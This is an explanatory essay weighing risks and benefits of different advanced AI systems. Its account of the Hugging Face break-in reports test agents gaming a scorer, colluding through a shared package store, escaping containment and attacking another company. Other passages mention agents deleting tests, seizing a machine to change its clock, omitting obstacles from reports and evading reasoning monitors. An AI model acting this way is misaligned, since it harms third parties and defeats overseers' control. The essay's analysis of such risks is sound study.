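# Whether all advanced AI is equally dangerous and equally promising, and how to weigh its risks against its benefits

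## What makes an AI system dangerous or promising?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or spotting a tumour on a scan. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. A general-purpose system, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, does many kinds, and "advanced AI" in public debate usually means the most capable of these systems. Doctors, scientists and teachers already use them, as do fraudsters and blackmailers. Many people conclude from this that all advanced AI is equally dangerous and equally promising, whichever company builds it. Testing that claim requires defining some terms, starting with "risk".

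### Risk, and what it depends on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A system with a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $1 million loss has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. So does a system with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, but few people would treat the two alike, since a society can absorb many small losses and may not recover from a huge one. It therefore helps to consider the whole risk profile, which covers the kinds of harm a system could cause and how likely and severe each one is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) puts the catastrophic end of the scale at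 harms such as several million deaths, and counts as existential any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Five things decide where a system falls on that scale. Capability is what the system can do, and how well. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance; two models may both be able to write a convincing phishing email, but one may nearly always refuse. Freedom to act is how much the system can do without a person's involvement. A chatbot that returns text leaves the next step to a person, whereas an agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no human oversight. Access is who can use the system. It may be limited to a few vetted customers, open to the paying public, or open to everyone, as with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Safeguards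 are the measures people add to prevent or limit harm, such as filters, monitoring and the means to shut the system down.

Training shapes both what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. Developers first have a model learn patterns from a large body of data. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and they reward it for results. A model that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test may learn to write better code, or to tamper with the test, or both.

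The risk from an AI system can change greatly even when its capability stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them tries once a year to commit fraud with it, making 1,000 attempts. If safeguards stop 900 of these, and one in five of the rest succeeds where the fraudster would otherwise have failed, at $5,000 each, the yearly loss is $100,000. Without the safeguards it would be $1 million. If the developer instead offers the same model, with safeguards, to 10,000 vetted customers of whom only one in 100,000 would try, the expected loss falls to $10. If the public version becomes an agent that contacts fifty victims per attempt instead of one, the loss could reach $5 million. Real estimates are much harder to make because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain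 scarce for most risks.

The words "where the fraudster would otherwise have failed" limit that sum to marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. Researchers try to assess marginal risk step by step when a developer considers releasing a model's weights.

Like a risk, a benefit has a likelihood and a size, and all five factors affect it too. An excellent diagnostic model helps no patient if hospitals aren't allowed to use it, and a filter that blocks honest chemists along with poisoners prevents useful work. A safeguard that reduces risk can therefore reduce benefit as well, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

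### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Other researchers use four or six categories, and Chin, who surveys many of these schemes, finds the choice among them fairly subjective. The division below follows Bengio and colleagues' but treats misalignment, one kind of malfunction, separately because it leads to the gravest scenarios.

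Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system, as when a swindler clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money. Of the dangers of AI, misuse has the fullest record of actual harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), using incident records from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, through the end of August 2026, reports that misuse incidents are numerous and rising fast, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. Such counts also rise when reporting improves, so they are better evidence that misuse is common than of how quickly it is growing.

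Misalignment means a system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer asks an agent to fix the code that makes a test fail, and the agent deletes the test. Milder forms occur in commercial products. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for two models launched in November 2026. OpenAI acknowledges there that the models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. When a model makes an ordinary error, such as inventing a drug dose, it fails at something its users wanted, and greater capability will tend to make such failures rarer. Greater capability makes misalignment worse, however, because a misaligned system may be succeeding at something nobody wanted.

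Loss of control is the extreme form of misalignment, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions and shows that some are stricter than others. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that ignored its operators for an afternoon, until someone cut the power, could meet the European definition but not the stricter one. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether loss of control is likely, or has already begun, results from this difference in definitions.

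The remaining route is harm to society from widespread use, which can occur even when nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. If thousands of firms each find that AI can do the work of their junior staff and stop hiring, a generation of school-leavers cannot get a first job, even though every system does what its buyer paid for. Chin adds that mass unemployment might in turn cause political instability, a second-order effect that risk assessments often neglect. People can also come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control over important institutions, even if no system resists them. Laboratory tests of a single model would not reveal harms like these, because they depend on how many people use such systems and for what.

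### A general-purpose technology

Economists call technologies whose effects spread this widely general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that was published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. Their general-purpose technologies, which include the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer, have three features. They are pervasive, meaning that many industries use them as an input. They have a lot of room to improve, and Jovanovic and Rousseau, who restate the criteria, stress that costs should keep falling as the technology gets better. They also have "innovational complementarities", meaning that each advance in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it. The electric motor, for instance, prompted inventions its makers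 had not thought of.

AI clearly has room to improve. It is also well on the way to being pervasive, though its use is uneven. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems by early 2026, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably under 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Complementarity is the hardest feature to check because it shows up years later in other people's inventions. The view of AI as a "normal technology" also starts from the likeness to electricity. But the economists' criteria apply to a technology as a whole, such as electricity, and not to a single product that uses it, such as a toaster. AI could therefore transform the economy even if individual AI systems differed enormously in the harm or good they could do.

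By late 2026 the strongest models can complete long, well-specified tasks but are much weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had its measurements updated on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a press account of the results, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research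 group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Three readings of the equality claim

People who call all advanced AI equally dangerous and equally promising may mean different things, and evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another.

Some mean that equally capable systems are equally risky. This conflicts with the arithmetic above, where the same model produced expected losses of $10 and $5 million. A more careful defender would say that the other factors matter in principle but make no difference in practice, because attackers find ways round every safeguard, customers demand ever more freedom for their agents, and developers who train in similar ways end up with models that have similar propensities. To refute this, researchers would have to compare systems of equal capability, or one model under two sets of arrangements, and show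 that rates of harm differ widely and still differ after attackers have had time to adapt. There is already a hint of such evidence. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become easier to "jailbreak" (talk past their safeguards), and Zvi notes that a change to what the models refuse repaired part of the damage. The models' knowledge presumably stayed much the same while the help a malicious user could extract from them changed. However, these were a developer's own tests before release, and they cannot show how long the repair will hold.

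Others mean that danger and benefit come from the same abilities, so nobody can have one without the other. The abilities are often the same. Chin observes that a model that knows enough biology to help with medical research may also help a malicious person develop a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about skills that help both to defend computer networks and to attack them. But it does not follow that the benefit and the danger are inseparable. A system, or a way of granting access, that kept most of a measured benefit and removed most of the matching danger would refute that claim. Candidates include narrow systems that never acquire the dangerous skill and arrangements that give it to defenders first.

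Abilities also seem less closely linked than this view requires. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's internal measurements, agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. This unevenness is evidence against treating "capability" as a single quantity that produces all the danger and all the benefit, though it does not prove that developers can remove a harmful skill without damaging related useful ones. Even if danger and benefit did have the same source, that would not make them equal in size, since most of what a school pupil gains from a biology tutor has nothing to do with the expertise that a weapon requires.

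The most modest version of the claim that all advanced AI is equally dangerous and equally promising holds that systems may well differ, but nobody can yet tell which are more dangerous or more promising. A test run before release by people with no stake in the outcome would refute this if its ranking of systems matched the harm they later did, even if it misjudged the absolute levels of harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The problem is getting worse in the most advanced models. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Zvi, records more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and more success in some tests at evading the monitors that read a model's intermediate reasoning.

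Even capability alone is hard to measure. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 per cent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates of this kind with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 per cent reliability, he found that models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the people METR times lack the background that a company's own staff have, and because its tasks are tidier than real work. But the gap is large enough that anyone who quotes a single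 figure for what AI can do should say how it was measured.

Comparisons between companies' systems can rest on unequal tests. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Outside researchers who are given access to a company still depend on its cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld most of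 the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That reason may be sound, but withholding the evidence leaves readers unable to check the conclusion.

Existing tests of capability easily distinguish a protein predictor from a frontier agent, and they also detect finer differences. OpenAI, for example, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. There is much more reason to doubt tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave, because a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test looks the same as one that would behave well anyway. But being unable to measure how dangerous two systems are is a poor reason to call them equally dangerous.

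## Is AI a tool like any other?

One common argument for treating all AI systems alike is that AI is a tool, and tools are only as good or bad as the people who use them. This argument combines three claims: tools are morally neutral, with no values of their own; the user decides what a tool does; and people can keep control of AI, as they do of a car or a power station. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A chainsaw has no values, for example, but it can still kick back and cut its user by accident.

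### Are tools morally neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the neutrality of technology in a 2014 essay whose title begins with the slogan "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that values are things people hold and act on, which objects can't do. He challenged anyone who claims that a bridge contains a value to point to it in the steel or on the blueprint. He rejected the answer that the designer put it there, because a large project has many designers, funders and officials who want different things. Pitt accepted that people's values influence what they build, but he denied that those values end up in the finished object.

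The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), saying that some designs settle a dispute in one group's favour. His best-known example was the low overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built across the parkways of Long Island, New York. Buses couldn't fit under them, so poorer and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, had trouble reaching the beach. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the authorities already banned buses from those parkways. But a low bridge keeps out tall vehicles whatever its builder intended. Winner also argued that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular way of organising people. His extreme case was the atomic bomb, which a country can't safely own without a strict chain of command.

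Pitt's account fits a hammer well. A hammer can drive a nail or break a window, and its design does little to favour either. The account fits a nuclear reactor less well, because any country that builds one needs trained operators, armed guards and somewhere to keep the waste for thousands of years, whatever its government. Pitt could reply that these needs come from physics and from people's wish to avoid radiation, so the values are still in the people. That seems right, but nobody can choose the reactor without the guards, so Winner's practical point holds even if Pitt is correct about where values are located.

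Developers decide which answers to reward when they train a language model, so one model may refuse to explain how to make a poison while another with the same knowledge of chemistry explains it. Comparing their answers reveals the difference, even though nobody can point to the value among a model's billions of numbers. Pitt could say that these are the developer's values, which the model records much as a book records its author's. If so, people, including the developer, are to blame for any harm. Some models could still be more dangerous than others, because objects without values can differ in which acts they make easy. A safety catch, for example, gives a gun no values but makes it less likely to go off by accident.

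The claim that the user decides is more convincing for ordinary requests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because only the sender knows how it will be used. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

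### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is the fullest case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They don't claim its effects are harmless or neutral, and they expect inequality, job losses and mass surveillance to be among its most important risks because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests.

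*AI as Normal Technology* first argues that methods can improve quickly while adoption takes decades. It separates the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of applications and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an AI code editor as an example of an application, and individuals using AI to create simple apps as an example of early adoption. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

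Adoption is slowest where mistakes cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting what doctors had already noticed. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives society time to adapt.

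Many people fear that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who expect superintelligence assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they focus on alignment, which means trying to ensure that such systems don't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining that power. They argue that people wouldn't have to outthink a machine unaided to do this, because human ability has always included the use of tools, and AI is one of those tools.

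They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where a person adds almost nothing to what the machine can do alone. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers give the fast parts to narrow automatic systems and leave people in charge of the whole. For AI, they recommend audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers and "least privilege", the security rule that each user or program gets only the access it needs. They don't want a person to approve every action, because a reviewer in that role tends to start approving things without checking them.

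They also doubt that a machine would cause a catastrophe by taking an order too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, they say, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

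They therefore oppose limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. Restriction would also make everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. Against phishing, that means email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They also favour regulating how people use AI over regulating its development. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, adds that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

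Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this strategy could backfire. Promoting open models would help society if AI is a normal technology, but it would make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone built one.

### Clarifications and critics

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer readers who took "normal" to mean unimportant by arguing that powerful technologies often have social effects nobody predicted, and that chatbots already do. Their central claim is that a long chain of causes connects better AI to changes in society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They also dispute that AI is already spreading at unprecedented speed. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from about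 11 to 12 per cent in a year. They are even more confident about safety, and write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

Their best-known critic is the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Alexander argues that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are close to the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they mean trained people with good data and software, not the unaided brain, and that chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election. Both points can be true. The disagreement is then about how much of the remaining error is due to chance, which researchers can measure by having people and machines forecast the same events.

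Alexander also thinks a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the machine, such as slow experiments, regulation and customers who don't change their habits. But they grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. The speed-up that METR's researchers estimated at Anthropic in October 2026 doesn't amount to a self-sustaining loop, but it makes that footnote more important than it was in 2025.

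Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to systems that could replace people in much of what they do, and argues that nobody should call this normal. That is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't address the argument about speed and control. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

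In July 2026, a company's AI systems harmed another company while the systems were still being tested. This is a more serious problem for the guide, which claims that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, known as a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to see everything the models could do.

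The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the investigators found that the instructions were clear: an agent was to use only the specified flaw, and would fail if it obtained the flag in any other way.

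Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of them, the specified flaw can't be used as the task requires. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't succeed in the intended way looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers and download four private code repositories. Around 95 per cent of the agents were copies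 of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right flags, but after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they had. "Wanted" and "expected" refer here to the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, which the investigators could read.

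Wijk and colleagues' account is more specific and explains why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company. But the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Neither report suggests that the agents aimed to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, came to the same view, according to Fortune (2026).

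The agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning described the attack as out of scope and unethical. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined in. They reasoned that joining would help the shared effort to cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and took no part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation.

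### Failed containment, or means that nobody chose?

There is strong evidence that people failed to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's own report, agents had been leaving one another messages in the software store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and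 failed to act on them.

Seen this way, the break-in was an industrial accident, in which a firm ran a hazardous test with weak containment. No one at OpenAI meant Hugging Face any harm, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, accepted this in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The missing precautions were also familiar. For instance, many agents shared the same login credentials, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software setup it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

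Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. OpenAI had specified which means to use, and the agents used others. Training seems to have encouraged this. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post that showed a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. People therefore caused this tendency without deciding that the model should have it.

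The comparison with ordinary tools fails here. A hammer in an unlocked shed stays there until somebody takes it. A reactor with a cracked containment vessel can do terrible damage, but engineers can work out from physics how the radiation will escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found weaknesses that neither the company nor the software's maker had known about, then divided up the work of exploiting them.

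The two readings are compatible, because both causes were probably necessary. Even with weak containment, agents that simply reported that their task was impossible would have done no harm, and stronger containment might have held the agents that OpenAI had. The weak containment gives people good reason to hold OpenAI responsible. But OpenAI's staff chose only the test, and nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, so the agents' behavior shows that the user doesn't always decide what an AI system does, at least when the system can act as well as answer.

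People did regain control of the agents. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model, so this was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense. But it took days, and luck may have helped. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

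The incident gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The remedies OpenAI now proposes, such as closer monitoring and several independent layers of security, are much like the ones they recommended. However, it also counts against three parts of their argument. A model that OpenAI never meant to release harmed another company, so the danger didn't depend on deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a robot that broke traffic laws to be shut down immediately, but OpenAI's staff saw the misbehaviour in June and let the run continue. They also expected agents that pursue a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI had trained its agents on many tasks, so they don't exactly fit that description, but they were both ineffective and dangerous. They spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, and broke into a company in the process.

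None of this shows that misalignment will cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to address whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. But misalignment on a smaller scale has already occurred, and it was not due to one company's carelessness alone, since Wijk and colleagues note that other developers' agents have also improvised message boards.

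The claim that control isn't particularly difficult is also hard to accept when one of the leading developers failed at it after several warnings. The hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments and may be less reassuring when tens of thousands of agents run at once. Roughly applied, the same improvement would still have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and it took only one to find working credentials for Hugging Face and post them where the others could read them.

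## Are narrow systems safer than general ones?

The main reason to expect narrow systems to be safer is that they can't form plans outside their domain. AlphaFold, for example, takes in a protein's chemical sequence and predicts its shape. It has no way to represent a server, a password or a person, so however good its predictions were, it couldn't have done what the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Those agents combined several unrelated skills, from attacking software to reading a research paper and dividing up work.

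Breadth also matters when a person means to do harm. Many harmful projects, like many useful ones, require every one of a series of steps to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has five independent steps and a beginner has a 50 per cent chance at each. The beginner's chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. A narrow tool that makes one step certain raises it to 6 per cent, while a general assistant that raises the chance at every step to 75 per cent raises it to 24 per cent. Now suppose an expert is certain of four steps but has only a 5 per cent chance at the fifth. A narrow tool for that step makes success certain, while the general assistant raises the chance to only 75 per cent. Experts may therefore gain more from a narrow system, and beginners more from a general one.

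### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it performs them). He thinks only humans have this combination so far, and he wants governments to stop companies from building machines that have it.

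The test is roughly a count of how many of three properties a system has: autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable, but only at Go. Aguirre regards systems like these as the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would take hard work to manage. He would not allow systems with all three until someone can show that they are controllable.

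Aguirre's reasoning rests on predictability. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it will still be playing chess. People can't be sure which subjects a general system will be able to handle or what sorts of things it will do. If the system is also autonomous, there is no person in place who might catch a surprise in time, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to succeed at whatever it attempts. The Hugging Face agents fell well short of the superhuman level that most worries Aguirre, but they had a good deal of all three properties and behaved much as one would expect from his argument.

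The three properties are hard to separate, however. Aguirre concedes that pushing any one of them very far tends to increase the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He also makes an exception in a footnote for an expert virology system, which he says should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and takes no actions. Counting how many of the three properties a system has would group this one with AlphaGo. That count is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing control of a system, but a poor guide to the risk of misuse, which depends on what the system is good at.

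Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* focuses on the exception. It argues that an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological abilities, and that the first society-wide harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. This is an opinion article and offers no data, but its logic matches the five-step example.

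### General ability from bounded services

If breadth in a single system is the problem, one answer is to spread it over many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed getting general ability from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One service would interpret a request, and others would suggest designs, build them, test them and monitor the results. When no existing service could do a job, a development service would create one that could. The collection could then do anything a single general agent could, without any part pursuing its own goal across the whole world.

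Drexler compares this to a large company, which has far more knowledge than any one employee because chemists, accountants and engineers each learn their own trade. His best example is translation. A superb translator might need knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job is only to turn one text into another, and planning beyond that job doesn't help. A system can therefore be narrow in its knowledge, like AlphaFold, or only in its task, like Drexler's translator.

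Drexler expects several gains in safety. Developers can test a product thoroughly before release because it doesn't rewrite itself in use. They can also limit the information and computing power that each service receives, and have some services check the work of others. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still holds that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without needing autonomous agents that have their own agendas.

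The industry has only partly followed this plan. Companies sell AI as services, but they mostly build those services on a few very general models, because they found that one model trained on a vast range of text could translate, write code and answer medical questions. The same companies now sell autonomous agents, which Drexler had argued would offer no compelling advantage over services.

Drexler devotes a chapter to the dangers that would remain. People could use the services maliciously, or to build the agents he hopes to avoid. Companies could offer products that people like but that harm them. Services that work together might also start to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no sharp line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent.

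The Hugging Face break-in lends some support to that last worry, since many agents with separate, bounded tasks turned them into a joint project. The comparison is imperfect, because nearly all the agents were copies of one general model, whereas Drexler's services would differ in training and purpose. But the break-in suggests that a bounded task does little to confine a system with the skills and access to go beyond it.

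### What AlphaFold does

Biology is a good test of these arguments because both narrow and general systems are useful there and the worst misuse could kill a great many people.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's laboratory DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species and looks for amino acids that have tended to change together during evolution, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. It then predicts a position for each atom and estimates how reliable the prediction is. In a contest that year, entrants predicted shapes that laboratories had determined but not yet published, and many of AlphaFold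 2's predictions were about as accurate as the laboratory measurements.

In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute made AlphaFold's structure predictions for more than 200 million proteins freely available, covering nearly every protein then known. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the prize announcement, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. Researchers at Oxford combined its predictions with their own measurements to work out the structure of a malaria parasite protein that is a leading vaccine target.

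Most of this benefit is faster research. Scientists still need to check the shapes AlphaFold predicts, which are less reliable for proteins that change shape or have no fixed one. AlphaFold also does nothing to shorten the clinical trials that follow, and there is far less evidence so far that it has made patients healthier.

Even so, AlphaFold is evidence that AI can bring benefits without matching dangers. It can't deceive its operators or break into a company, and knowing a protein's shape is only a small part of what someone would need to poison people. Aguirre estimates that it also took only about 1/100,000 of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-4.

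### Models that design biology

AlphaFold describes proteins that exist. Other narrow models propose new ones, and here narrowness offers less reassurance.

The benefits are already visible in the laboratory. In January 2025 a team that included David Baker, who won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, reported that proteins designed with AI had protected mice from lethal doses of cobra toxins. The following month the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model that was trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

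Some developers of biological models foresaw misuse and withheld training data to limit it. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and the released model performs poorly on them as a result. EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin data before training the openly released version of its protein model, ESM3. Withholding data makes a narrow system even narrower, in the area where broad ability would be most dangerous. It also makes the system less useful to vaccine researchers, who would have liked a model that works well on human viruses. The protection can be partly undone, since outside researchers later found that further training could restore some of what Evo 2 lacked.

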